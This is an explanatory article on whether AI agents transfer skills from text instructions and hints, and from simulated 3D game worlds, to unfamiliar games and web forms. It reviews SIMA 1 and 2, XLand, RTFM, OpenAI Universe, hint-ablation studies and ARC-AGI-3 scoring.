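# Transfer from simple instructions and hints across simulated 3D worlds and to web forms and CAPTCHAs

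## The question, and how one agent can use both a game and a web page

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a model that repeatedly observes an environment and acts in it. Some agents play video games set in simulated 3D worlds, where they walk around, gather things, fight and work through menus. Others, called computer-use agents, operate ordinary software through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. They fill in web forms, and some attempt CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. Although playing games and using software look very different, a person does both with the same keyboard and mouse, and for about a decade researchers have tried to build a single agent to do both.

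The idea that practice in games will help an agent use web pages rests on three claims. The first is that a short text cue is enough to start the agent on a task it has not practised. The second is that skill carries over from one 3D world to another, so that an agent that learned to gather wood in one game can gather it in a second game with different graphics, menus and rules. The third and boldest is that skill gained in 3D worlds carries over to web pages. Evidence for one claim gives little support to the others. An agent may follow a new instruction in the game it trained on but fail in another game, and an agent that copes with ten unfamiliar games may still have learned nothing that helps it use a drop-down menu.

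Transfer is an improvement in one setting caused by training in another. Most of the difficulty is in showing that the training caused the improvement.

### The loop

An agent of this kind runs in a cycle. The software shows a picture of the screen, the agent picks a key press or a mouse action, the software carries it out, and a new picture comes back. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, put the cycle into two formulas, one for the agent's choice and one for what the software does with it. With most of the symbols spelled out as words, they are:

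$$\text{action} \sim \pi(\text{task}, \text{history})$$

$$S(\text{state}, \text{action}) = (\text{new state}, \text{new observation})$$

Here "task" means what the agent is given at the start, mainly a text instruction such as "gather wood". The history is the observations and actions so far. The policy $\pi$ is the rule for choosing actions, here a neural network. It uses the instructions and observations to give each possible action a probability, and the agent draws its next action from those probabilities. In the second formula, $S$ is the program the agent is using. It takes its current state and the action, and returns a new state and a new observation, usually a screenshot.

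The first formula applies to any kind of program $S$. If a browser replaces the game, the policy still receives pictures and text and still outputs clicks and keys. One agent can therefore be connected to both without any redesign, though this doesn't guarantee that it will act sensibly in either.

### Two tasks, step by step

*SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) gives "Go to the campfire" as its example of the basic commands the team's first game-playing agent could follow. The agent carries out this command roughly as follows.

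1. The agent receives the instruction and a frame of the game. No campfire is in view.
2. It moves the mouse to the right. The camera turns, and the next frame shows a different stretch of ground.
3. It keeps turning until something that looks like a fire appears in the distance.
4. It nudges the view until the fire sits near the middle of the frame, then holds down the W key to walk.
5. New frames arrive while it walks. A tree blocks the path, so it steps sideways and corrects its heading.
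6. The fire now fills much of the frame. The agent releases the key and reports that it has arrived.

In a web example, a form has fields for a name, an email address and a country, and the agent receives the three values with an instruction to submit them. The actions below come from *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation for letting its model Claude operate a desktop.

1. The agent requests a screenshot and finds the label "Name" with a box beside it.
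2. It clicks on the box, at a position such as (640, 310), and types the name.
3. It clicks on the email box and types the address. It can send several clicks and keystrokes as one batch, which the surrounding program runs in order, stopping at the first failure.
4. The country field is a drop-down list. Anthropic advises keyboard shortcuts where a list proves awkward with the mouse, so the agent presses Tab to reach the field and picks the country with the keyboard.
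5. It takes a new screenshot and compares each field with the instruction.
6. It clicks "Submit", waits for the page to load, and takes a last screenshot, which shows either a confirmation or an error message.

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, describes the same cycle and names form filling as one of its uses. It also tells developers to have the agent stop and ask the user immediately before certain actions, including submitting something to a third party on the user's behalf and solving a CAPTCHA.

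### What the tasks have in common

Both tasks require the agent to read, since games, like forms, are full of text, including menus, item names and prompts showing which button to hold. Both also require it to find a target in an image from a description such as "campfire" or "email address", and then to check the result. Checking is easy to leave out, and an agent that walks to the wrong fire has made much the same mistake as one that submits a form with an empty field. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes a step worked without checking, and suggests giving it a standing instruction to take a new screenshot after every step.

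Aggarwal and Welleck give a similar list for software and physical environments (see the surroundings, locate a target, act on it precisely, explore). They treat time as the main difference, since a screen often changes slowly while the physical world keeps moving. Between a game and a web form, pointing and camera control are also main differences.

### Pointing, the camera and the clock

Pointing on a web form is absolute, so the agent gives a pixel's position, counted from the top left corner of the screenshot, and the click lands there. Most first-person games use relative pointing, which depends on how far the mouse moves. *Pointer Lock 2.0* (2026), a draft standard from W3C, which sets rules for web browsers, describes how a game can hide the cursor, use mouse movement to rotate the player's camera, and let that movement continue past the edge of the screen. While the pointer is locked,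 the browser reports how far the mouse has moved, and the cursor's coordinates don't change.

The same relative mouse movement may turn the view by ten degrees in one game and sixty in another, depending on the sensitivity setting. In *Game-TARS*, a report on an agent trained on hundreds of games, ByteDance Seed (2025) multiplied the mouse movements in each training segment by a random factor. The agent then had to work out the right scale from the effects of its own earlier movements, an adjustment that web forms never require. This is an example of in-context learning, in which a model adapts to its prompt or recent history without any change to its weights, the numbers set by training.

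Camera control involves more than pointing. In a 3D world, what the agent sees next depends on how it moves, its target may be behind it or behind a wall, and the same object appears to change size and shape as the agent approaches. The nearest equivalent on a web page is scrolling, which moves a flat picture up and down.

A game also usually keeps running while the model computes its next action, whereas a form will wait, and Anthropic's tool includes an action that pauses for up to five minutes. According to *Lumine* (2025), another report on an agent for 3D games, agents built for ordinary screen work usually take several seconds to produce a single action; ByteDance Seed modelled play at intervals of 50 to 100 milliseconds. Researchers can remove this difference by pausing the game while the model computes. ByteDance Seed did this in its tests on browser games, so those scores don't measure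 the ability to keep up with a running game.

Games and web pages also overlap more than the two traces suggest. Many 3D games have inventories and crafting menus that the player works with an ordinary cursor, so an agent "trained in 3D worlds" has probably had a fair amount of practice clicking on small flat boxes. Browsers can also run 3D games, which is why there is a web standard for hiding the cursor. A good score on a "web game" is therefore evidence that an agent can play games, but very little evidence that it can fill in forms.

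Software can also make controlling a camera in 3D more like clicking through a form. Aggarwal and Welleck gave a computer-use agent viewers for navigation, 3D scans and video, in which it could move and rotate the view with buttons and keyboard shortcuts. Each operation finished before the next began, and nothing moved while the model was computing. The agent placed between first and sixth in four competitions. This result bears on whether skill with software transfers to 3D, which is the reverse of the claim about web pages.

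### Instructions and hints

A text cue can be an instruction, which states the task, or a hint, which helps with the task without stating it, for example by saying which key jumps or when to wait. Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019) make nearly the same distinction in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*. They separate settings where language is part of the task itself from settings where it is unnecessary but useful. Their example of the useful kind is a note that the player must jump over rolling skulls and walk under bouncing ones.

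ByteDance Seed's prompts for unfamiliar browser games separate instructions from hints. For a platform game called Jump Only, the instruction is "Avoid obstacles and jump to the finish line." A list of keys, a short tutorial and a hint appear above it. The hint explains that the agent cannot keep pressing left or right and must wait until it lands before jumping again. The prompt for a game about steering a plane has only the two steering keys, an option to do nothing, and an instruction to avoid the obstacle ahead.

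So when an agent does well in a new game "from text", it matters which text it was given. Success at Jump Only with all of that help would not show that the one-line instruction was enough. Finding out what the hint contributed requires running the game again without it.

The distinction between stating a task and explaining how to do it can be blurry, because a long sequence of instructions may do both. Luketina and colleagues point out that the full sequence is often not needed to solve the underlying problem.

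### OpenAI Universe, and why it came too early

In December 2016 OpenAI released *Universe*, a platform that put a thousand environments, including Atari games, Flash games and browser tasks, behind one interface. Each environment ran on a remote desktop, and the agent received the pixels of the screen and sent back keyboard and mouse events. The browser tasks included 80 small exercises, from clicking a given button to replying to a message in a simulated email client, and a flight-booking task in which the agent had to use a search form on a recorded copy of a real site. The companion paper, *World of Bits*, develops the web tasks. OpenAI wanted an agent that could use its experience in some environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly, and it promised a benchmark for measuring transfer.

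Most of the training used either reinforcement learning or imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, researchers train a policy by rewarding successful attempts. The policy should maximise the expected value of $\sum_k \gamma^k r_{k+1}$, where $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In imitation learning, they train the policy to reproduce recorded human actions. Reinforcement learning worked on Pong and several racing games. On some browser tasks, the agent had trouble achieving any success to learn from, so OpenAI turned to human demonstrations.

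In the three-field form, for example, if the reward comes only after a correct submission, an agent that begins with random clicks and keystrokes will practically never type a valid email address, let alone the right one, so it gets no reward to learn from. The task was harder still because the environments ran in real time, and OpenAI noted in the software's documentation that a successful agent could not take "thinking breaks". OpenAI later deprecated Universe in favour of another library, Retro.

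Andrej Karpathy, who worked on the web-page agent, called the effort "way too early" in an interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Rewards were too sparse, and the network lacked the representations that a language model now supplies.

Developers today build agents from a base model, which is a pretrained language or vision-language model. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on narrower data, such as recorded gameplay or sequences of clicks. Before it controls a mouse, the base model has already been trained on a lot of text about forms, countries and campfires. This pretraining largely solved the problem that made Universe fail, but it also made transfer harder to measure, because the agent no longer starts untrained.

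### How new is new?

To test whether an agent can generalise, researchers evaluate it on something held-out, meaning excluded from its training. This can be a task, a whole environment or a kind of interface, and a result means little unless the reader knows which.

| What is new | In a 3D game | On the web |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | A familiar game, loaded from a saved position absent from training | A familiar form with one field already filled in |
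| Task | A familiar game with an instruction absent from training | A familiar site with a different errand |
| Environment | A game absent from training, with its own graphics, menus and rules | A website absent from training |
| Kind of interface | A 3D world, for an agent trained only on web pages | A web page, for an agent trained only in 3D worlds |

The SIMA Team makes such a distinction for games. All of its tests begin from held-out saved positions, and some take place in games the agent never trained on. Mind2Web, a collection of over 2,000 tasks on 137 websites, makes a similar distinction for the web. *Towards Omni-dimensional GUI Agent Navigation with Masked Trajectory Prediction* (2026) describes it as a test on unseen tasks, websites and domains (subject areas such as travel).

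The rows are not strictly ordered by difficulty. Walking to a campfire in an unfamiliar game may well be easier than a long crafting job in a familiar one. Reports often call such tests zero-shot, meaning that the agent faces something new without further training or worked examples. A zero-shot prompt can still contain a tutorial and a hint.

### A high score is not yet transfer

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on 3D games and the resulting agent then completes 70 out of 100 web forms. That looks like a triumph for the claim about web pages. But if the base model could already complete 70, the games contributed nothing, and if it could complete 80, they did harm. An agent that rose from 5 to 20 would have a far worse score and much better evidence. What counts is the difference

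$$\text{transfer} = \text{score}_{\text{web}}(\text{base model} + \text{games}) - \text{score}_{\text{web}}(\text{base model})$$

with everything else held equal, and the final score alone cannot supply it.

OpenAI states that its GPT-5.4 model received new training for operating software, so an agent built on that model would already have web skills. ByteDance Seed trained its game agent partly on recorded work in desktop and web applications. A high web score from such an agent could come from the games, the web recordings or the base model. Even the subtraction above fails if the "games" part of the training includes web data, so a transfer study needs suitable control groups.

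*InfiniteWeb* (2026) shows what better evidence could look like, though it studies synthetic websites rather than games. It compares a baseline model with the same model after training on those websites, using OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and picks out cases where the baseline failed in every repeated run and the trained model succeeded consistently. In one, the trained model spent 15 steps typing, scrolling, clearing the box and trying again until it found the option for Arabic. In another, it completed all 13 steps of a software installation, while the baseline stopped at the search results. These cases can't show how large the overall gain was, because the selection leaves out any task that got worse. In the selected cases, the trained model improved mostly by persisting and finishing the task. If 3D games teach anything useful for web forms, it could plausibly be habits like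 these, because they don't depend on how the mouse works.

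## Controlled experiments on instructions and hints in purpose-built worlds

The best-controlled evidence on short text cues comes from worlds that researchers built for the experiments, often a single room with a few objects. The researchers choose every word the agent reads and every object it sees, so they know which combinations are new to it.

Agents in these experiments have a language-conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid o, g)$, which chooses an action $a$ from an observation $o$ and a text goal $g$. An agent that ignores the text in effect has the policy $\pi(a \mid o)$. Success on a task may not show which policy an agent has. For example, if a cup is the only object in the room and the instruction is "lift the cup", an agent that lifts whatever it finds will succeed.

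### A test that requires reading

The usual solution is to train on some verb-object pairs and test on others. Suppose ten verbs and ten objects make 100 instructions. The researchers train the agent on 80 and hold out 20, two for each verb and two for each object. If "lift the chair" is held out, the agent has lifted eight other objects and done eight other things to the chair, but it has never lifted the chair. If it does so when told to, it has learned "lift" and "chair" as separate parts that it can recombine, because memorising the 80 training instructions wouldn't be enough.

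The score has to be compared with what an agent would get without reading, which depends on the room.

| What the room allows | Score on held-out pairs without reading |
|---|---|
| Ten objects, with ten possible actions on each | 1% |
| Two objects, with ten possible actions on each | 5% |
| Two objects, and an agent that always lifts one, when every test is about lifting | 50% |
| One object, with one thing to do to it | 100% |

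The first two rows assume that the agent picks at random among everything it could do. An agent that picks only among the 80 pairs rewarded in training would get 1.25% of the trained instructions right and none of the held-out ones. A score of 50% would be excellent in the first room but would not show any skill in the third.

### Learning words in a room

Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017), in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, ran an early version of this test with colours and shapes. Their agent knew no language at the start. It stood in a room with two objects, received a word, and got a reward of 1 for choosing the matching object or −1 for choosing the other. The 59 words described shapes, colours, patterns, relative sizes and shades. The agent learned nothing from rewards alone, even after millions of episodes. It learned once the researchers added exercises such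 as predicting the next frame and guessing the instruction from the image.

They then trained the agent on about 90% of the colour-shape pairs and tested it on the rest. In the test rooms, the wrong object also came from the held-out pairs, so the agent couldn't find the target by ruling out something familiar. It followed instructions using the new pairs, even in a version of the experiment where it had never received a colour or shape word alone. "Larger" and "smaller" carried over to new shapes almost perfectly, but "lighter" and "darker" carried over to new colours less well. The published curves average the best five of 16 training settings, so they don't show how reliably the method works.

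The same work includes a small controlled transfer experiment in which three agents learned the same 20 shape words. One had already learned 20 other shape words, one had learned only "ball" and "tv", and one was untrained. The agent that started with two words learned notably faster than the untrained one, which suggests that much of early training goes into learning to see and move. Learning appeared to speed up further as the vocabulary grew. This is transfer in the strict sense, but only from one set of words to another in the same kind of room.

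*Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) tested an agent on new combinations of verbs and objects. The agent was trained to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. When told to lift the others, it did so with near-perfect accuracy. There were two objects in the room, so lifting one at random would have succeeded half the time. In a harder version, the agent had to put one of three small objects on a bed or a tray. It succeeded more than 90% of the time with objects it had previously only lifted, whereas guessing both the object and the destination would succeed about one time in six.

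The movements were mostly familiar to the agent. Hill and colleagues point out that lifting in their simulator hardly depends on an object's shape, so an agent that can lift a pencil already has the skill to lift a helicopter. The experiment is good evidence that the agent recombined words, but it provides little evidence that the agent could learn a new movement from an instruction.

Further experiments, with five agents in each condition, tested what the result depended on. When there were only ten objects and agents practised putting with three of them, their accuracy on the other seven was 63%. Agents trained on the equivalent task in a flat grid seen from above reached only 40%, despite near-perfect scores in training. Making the grid's view move with the agent raised this to 60%. So most of the advantage of the 3D room came from having a view centred on the agent, which a 2D world can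 also provide.

The agent failed most clearly on negation. It learned instructions such as "find something that is not a box" in a room with two objects, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Objects negated in training | Accuracy on those objects | Accuracy on new objects |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

After training with six objects, the agent followed familiar instructions perfectly but did worse than chance on new ones, because it tended to walk to the object it was supposed to avoid. When it was trained with more words, it did worse in training but better on the test.

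### Learning a new name from one exposure

All these tests use words the agent has practised, but in *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow*, Hill, Tieleman and colleagues (2020) tested whether an agent could learn a new word within a single episode. In each episode, the agent first walks round a room with three objects. When it looks at one, a line of text names it with a nonsense word, such as "This is a dax". The program then moves the agent and the objects to new positions and gives an instruction such as "Pick up a dax". The names change in every episode, so the agent can't store them in its weights. It has to remember which word went with which object, so this is in-context learning. The naming sentences are hints in the sense used here because they state no task, but without them the agent can't tell which object the instruction refers to.

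Random choice gives 33%, and a standard recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the past, did no better. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reached 98%, as did a design with a memory that stored each image under the words that accompanied it. Both needed additional training in which the agent reconstructs its own observations, and without it they scored at chance.

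The ability carried over almost perfectly to unfamiliar objects when the agent had trained on 20 different objects, and dropped substantially only when it had trained on three. Changing the number of objects in the room reduced accuracy more. An agent trained with three objects in the room at a time was about 70% accurate with five and about 50% with eight. When the agent learned a name from one object and then had to pick up a different object of the same kind, it was 55% accurate. Training on this kind of task raised accuracy to 88% on categories the agent had never seen.

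### XLand and AdA: goals written as formulas

DeepMind then tried far greater variety. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, built XLand, a program that generates 3D worlds and games for up to three players. A goal in XLand is a logical formula made from simple statements about the world, called predicates. For example:

$$g = (\text{hold purple sphere} \wedge \text{near yellow sphere}) \vee \text{see opponent}$$

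Here $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". An episode lasts 900 steps, and the agent earns a reward at every step where its formula is true. The agent receives the formula in encoded form, so these results don't show that it could follow a sentence typed in English. They do extend the verb-object test to a huge number of combinations.

The final agent earned some reward in 95% of held-out tasks, including all those that humans could do. It could also play versions of capture the flag, a game absent from its training. A task counts toward the 95% if the agent is rewarded on just one of 900 steps, so average return is a better measure. On a set of hand-designed tasks, the agent's average return was 585, at least 65% of the best possible.

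AdA, the agent in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, also had to cope with changing rules. In its version of XLand, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace both with a purple cube. Depending on the task, the agent sees these rules, sees parts of them, or has to discover them. A visible rule is a kind of hint, but AdA's goals and rules were also written in a synthetic language.

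AdA gets several attempts at the same task. The world resets between attempts, but the agent keeps its memory and its weights stay fixed. In a task called Wrong Pair Disappears, it spends the first attempts trying combinations, including dead ends, and later goes straight to the right objects. Additional attempts improved its score on over 80% of the held-out tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, although the humans reported lag that may have lowered their scores.

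AdA's failures seem to reflect its training. Humans solved a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA didn't. The team notes that this situation is extremely rare in XLand. Agents trained on 25 billion tasks also did better than agents of the same size trained on 200 million.

### Reading a manual

Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2019), in *RTFM*, tested an agent on written rules in English. Their world is not 3D. It is a grid of 6 by 6 or 10 by 10 squares, and each square contains words in place of pictures. The agent receives a goal, such as "Defeat the Order of the Forest", and a short manual. To win, it has to work through a chain like this:

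1. The manual lists goblins as members of the Order of the Forest.
2. The goblin on the grid is a fire goblin.
3. According to the manual, "fanatical" weapons defeat fire monsters.
4. There is a fanatical sword on the grid, so the agent must pick it up before it fights.

A second monster and a second weapon are decoys. The program reshuffles the facts for every game, and no assignment of monsters, teams and weapons appears in both training and testing, so the agent can't win by remembering that swords beat goblins.

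In the simplest version, where the manual is easier to use than in the example above, an agent designed to relate the goal, the manual and the grid won 83% of new games on the small grid and 66% on the larger one. A plainer network that also received the text won 25% and 13%, so an agent given a manual also needs a network that can use it. The better agent's results had a spread of about 21 points, so the 83% figure is not very stable. The manuals were built from templates, which makes them far more regular than a real game's instructions.

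### What small worlds leave out

Most of these agents began with no vocabulary, which makes the experiments unusually easy to interpret. When such an agent lifts a helicopter that it had only looked at before, it can't be drawing on text about helicopters, as a modern agent built from a base model always might be.

But small worlds leave out much of what makes a new game difficult. XLand's controls and physics never change, and its movable objects come in three colours and four shapes. A new task there rearranges familiar parts, whereas an unfamiliar commercial game, like those DeepMind later used for its SIMA agents, can have different keys, menus and rules all at once. Success at recombining words in a room gives little reason to expect success in such a game. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that even their most realistic room is much simpler and more regular than the real world.

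A small world can also make a method look worse than it is. In the negation test, the naming test and XLand, agents did better on new material when their training was more varied, so an agent that fails after training on six words might succeed after training on a hundred.

### Agents that succeed without the instruction

Recent work on simulated robots shows why it matters how well a model scores without reading the instructions. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and researchers often test them on 3D tabletop tasks. *LangForce* (2026) compares such a model with a copy trained without any instructions. Over 24 tasks, the normal model succeeded 47.8% of the time and the copy 44.6%. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that a model could usually infer the task from the image alone, as in the last row of the first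 table above.

Other researchers changed the instructions in different ways. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) reports that masking the instruction during training lowered scores by at most 6.0 percentage points on LIBERO, a popular set of these tasks. When *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) left the instruction blank only at test time, one model's success rate hardly changed on tasks about choosing objects but fell significantly on longer tasks. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), researchers replaced a request to put salad dressing in a basket with "fdsgfdsgsd". The robot made nearly the same movements and still picked up the salad dressing. When they removed the bottle, the robot grasped at the air where it usually stood.

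Some models ignore their instructions, but Wulff (2026) found in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* that two newer ones reacted strongly to an empty instruction, and especially to changed directions. They reacted much less when the instruction named an object that wasn't there. A blank-instruction test alone would have missed this difference, because it can show that a model needs some text, but you have to change a particular word to find out whether the model uses it.

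### How much does a hint add?

Several studies from 2026 ran the same task with and without a piece of text. Most of their agents start from pretrained models, and most of the tests use text or 2D games, so the studies measure the effect of hints better than they measure skill in 3D worlds.

*Memphis* (2026) reports one of the largest effects. In this simulation, an agent has to obtain parts and get lamps made on a budget. In the hint condition, the agent is told where to buy parts, who can wire them, and that phone stands work well but are scarce. The model Sol produced an average of 9.2 lamps per trial with the hint and 1.0 without it. The 95% intervals, 7.4 to 11.2 and 0.0 to 2.6, are far apart even though the test used only five random starting conditions. Without the hint, the agent turned down good folding stands because it compared their price with that of an electrical part instead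 of with the budget. The hint supplied facts that were slow to discover, including much of the solution, so the gain doesn't show that a brief, less informative hint would help as much.

*Witness* (2026) separates discovering rules from applying them. Players of its puzzle games normally have to work out the rules, but in one experiment the researchers added the true rules to the prompt. They also prepared a control text of the same length that revealed no rules, to check whether additional guidance helps by itself. Given the rules, the model Opus 5 solved every level of the validation games. Models that the researchers had trained by reinforcement learning gained less. Their scores improved by over 31% in one case, but they also tended to reason about the rules until they ran out of room to write a plan. In one example, the share of responses without a plan rose from 2% to 57%.

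A hint can also change what an agent does without making it much more successful. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports a test of the model Jev in BabyAI-Text, a grid world described in words. Jev completed 25.6% of missions with added instructions and 20.8% without them. It completed 24 missions only with the instructions and 12 only without them, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065). With the instructions, turns rose from 7% to 28% of Jev's actions, but 94% of its forward moves still ran into an obstacle, compared with 96% without them.

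Stronger models may need less help. *AtariBench* (2026) tested models with and without text notices of scoring, losing a life or restarting. The notices significantly improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores in two of four games. Without them, weaker models could stall in Breakout after losing a ball because they didn't press the button to serve another. The notices made no significant difference for the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro in any of the four games, presumably because it could read the same information off the screen.

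Removing text that looks like a minor detail can make a model fail. *The Blindfolded Controller* (2026) reports on a model that chose actions in small control tasks. In a highway driving task, three wordings of the goal changed the result by at most 0.1 points. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill, the researchers kept the names of the actions but removed the explanations. The model then pushed right for all 300 steps and never reached the flag. That was in only two runs, too few to show how common the problem is. Adding a false statement that the car brakes on its own also did harm, lowering the return by 1.1.

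The timing of hints further complicates the comparison. *FlashAdventure* (2025), which tests agents on point-and-click adventure games, cut walkthroughs into hints and supplied one only when the agent had stopped making progress. Without hints, the model reached one milestone in 1,000 turns. Because these hints come where the agent is stuck, its progress with them largely reflects its ability to carry out someone else's solution.

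### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, takes the opposite approach and removes almost all text. It is a set of 2D puzzle games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player is not told the rules or the goal. The foundation's prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game, that it should try to win, and how to reply. Each game has several levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. Nothing moves until the player acts.

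Scoring depends on efficiency. For each completed level, with a cap for unusually short solutions,

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{actions in the human benchmark}}{\text{actions the agent took}}\right)^2$$

An agent that takes 100 actions on a level where the human benchmark is 10 scores 1% for that level. A very low score can therefore mean either that the agent failed to solve levels or that it solved them inefficiently. The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

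In March 2026 the leading models scored between 0.10% and 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. By early September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

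The gap between 70.3% and 100% comes from the harness, the program that surrounds a model and determines what it sees and remembers. GPT-6 Astra showed a similar gap, scoring 99.9% with OpenAI's harness (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). The harness may also account for some of the progress since March, when the foundation's official tests used none. In September, the standard harness let a model choose which notes to carry forward.

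An earlier experiment shows how uneven the effect can be. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the rest. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0.0% on another. The first result means that the model could already read the grid and control the game but lacked a good way of organising its play.

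These games are 2D and turn-based, so the scores don't show that a model can explore a 3D world, and a score of 100% doesn't show that it follows instructions. But the scores do affect how to interpret the hint experiments, because a model that can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game may succeed without using the hint in its prompt. The run without the hint therefore matters more as models improve.

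## Tests in games kept out of training: SIMA 1 and SIMA 2

Google DeepMind has used commercial video games to test whether two of its agents, SIMA 1 and SIMA 2, could transfer skills from one 3D world to another. SIMA stands for Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent. DeepMind introduced SIMA 1 in March 2024 and SIMA 2 in November 2025, and published a full paper on SIMA 2 that December.

Scoring is harder in a commercial game than in a purpose-built world, which can report whether the agent lifted a cube, because a commercial game generally doesn't expose its internal state. DeepMind relied partly on software that reads on-screen text, such as a message that the player has collected wood, and partly on people who watched videos of the agent. The judges for SIMA 1 had each played the game for at least 16 hours. They were told to fail any attempt in which the agent did something irrelevant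 first, even if it then completed the task.

### SIMA 1 and ten-second instructions

*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes how SIMA 1 learned by imitating recorded human play in more than ten 3D environments. In some sessions, one person watched the screen and told another what to do. In others, people played freely, and instructions were added later to match what they had done. The agent received the screen image and an instruction and returned keyboard and mouse actions. The games kept running while it computed them.

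Most of the instructions were for tasks a player can do in under about ten seconds, such as "turn left" or "climb the ladder". Short tasks like these recur in many games, and a user can combine them into longer ones. The user has to do the planning, though, so SIMA 1's results don't show whether it could carry out a long task by itself.

An agent trained on recordings can also learn what players usually do in a given spot and pay little attention to the instruction. To counter this, the researchers computed SIMA 1's preferences twice, with and without the instruction, and exaggerated the difference:

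$$\pi_{\text{final}} = \pi(\text{image}, \text{instruction}) + \lambda\,[\pi(\text{image}, \text{instruction}) - \pi(\text{image})]$$

Here $\pi$ is the score the policy gives each action before converting the scores to probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the agent is by a tree and the instruction is "go to the ship". Chopping scores 2 with or without the instruction, while turning towards the ship scores 1.5 with it and 0.5 without it. With $\lambda = 1$, chopping stays at 2 and turning rises to 2.5, so the agent turns. In the research environments, SIMA 1 did noticeably worse without this correction, although it still followed instructions much of the time.

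### Leaving one game out

To measure transfer, Abi Raad and colleagues trained a specialist agent on recordings from one environment, the main agent on recordings from all environments, and a zero-shot agent on recordings from all except the specialist's. Another version of the agent received no instructions in training or testing. Google DeepMind's *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024) gives the agents' approximate average scores as percentages of the specialist's score in each environment.

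| Agent | Had it trained to act in the test environment? | Average score relative to the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | Yes, and nowhere else | 100% |
| Main agent | Yes, and in the others | About 165% |
| Zero-shot agent | No, only in the others | About 90% |
| Agent without instructions | Yes, but without text | Just above 30% |

The main agent's lead is good evidence of transfer in the strict sense. All but one of the agents trained for 1.2 million steps, so the lead came from the additional recordings and not from longer training. It was statistically significant in each of the seven environments tested, which had nearly 1,500 tasks in total. The agent without instructions scored low, which shows that most of the tasks required reading the instructions.

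The zero-shot agent's 90% is more striking but needs more qualification, because it is a percentage of what the specialist achieved, and the specialists were not very good. The two kinds of agent also tended to succeed at different things. Zero-shot agents could follow instructions common to many games, such as "go down the hill", and could pick out an object by its colour. It also helped them that most games use the left mouse button to grab or interact with things. Specialists were better at actions peculiar to one game. A zero-shot agent could therefore come close to a specialist's average while having learned almost nothing about what made the new game different.

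The researchers also did not hold the games out completely. They had fine-tuned SIMA 1's pretrained vision components on images from some of the games, so part of the zero-shot agent's visual system was trained on those games even though the agent had never acted in them. Goat Simulator 3, in which the player is a goat in a world with exaggerated physics, avoids this problem because the vision components were not trained on it. The zero-shot agent performed about as well as the specialist there too, but the researchers had relatively little data for that game, so its specialist was probably easier to match. They also trained each comparison agent only once.

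On a separate set of tasks in No Man's Sky, a game about exploring planets, SIMA 1 succeeded 34% of the time, while the agent without instructions succeeded 11% of the time. Human players who knew the game reached only 60%, partly because the judging was strict. One human attempt failed because the player opened the starship's menu before recharging a mining tool.

### How DeepMind built SIMA 2

SIMA 1 had learned its vocabulary only from the instructions in its gameplay recordings. SIMA 2 starts from Gemini, Google's family of language and vision models, so it begins with a far larger vocabulary and a lot of general knowledge. *SIMA 2* describes the training in roughly these stages:

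1. The team started with Gemini Flash-Lite, a model that is less capable than Gemini Pro but fast enough for real-time play.
2. It collected human gameplay from ten environments, seven of them commercial games. As with SIMA 1, some recordings came from a pair of people. A "Setter" gave live instructions and a "Solver" controlled the character, so each instruction came before the actions it led to. The team cut most of the recordings into short stretches with one instruction each.
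3. People don't usually write down their reasoning while they play. The team therefore had Gemini Pro add reasoning and dialogue to a relatively small number of good examples. This "bridge data" links what the user asks for with what the agent thinks, says and does.
4. The team fine-tuned Flash-Lite on both kinds of data, mixed with ordinary material from Gemini's pretraining so that the model would keep its other abilities.
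5. Finally, it used reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. Each task had a saved game position, an instruction and a test for success. Some were questions about what was on the screen. The games reserved for testing were left out of this stage as well.

The finished agent receives video frames and writes its actions as text, which a program converts into key presses, clicks and relative mouse movements. It has no access to the game's internal state. The ten environments are far fewer than the hundreds of games used for Game-TARS, but each is a large world with many possible tasks.

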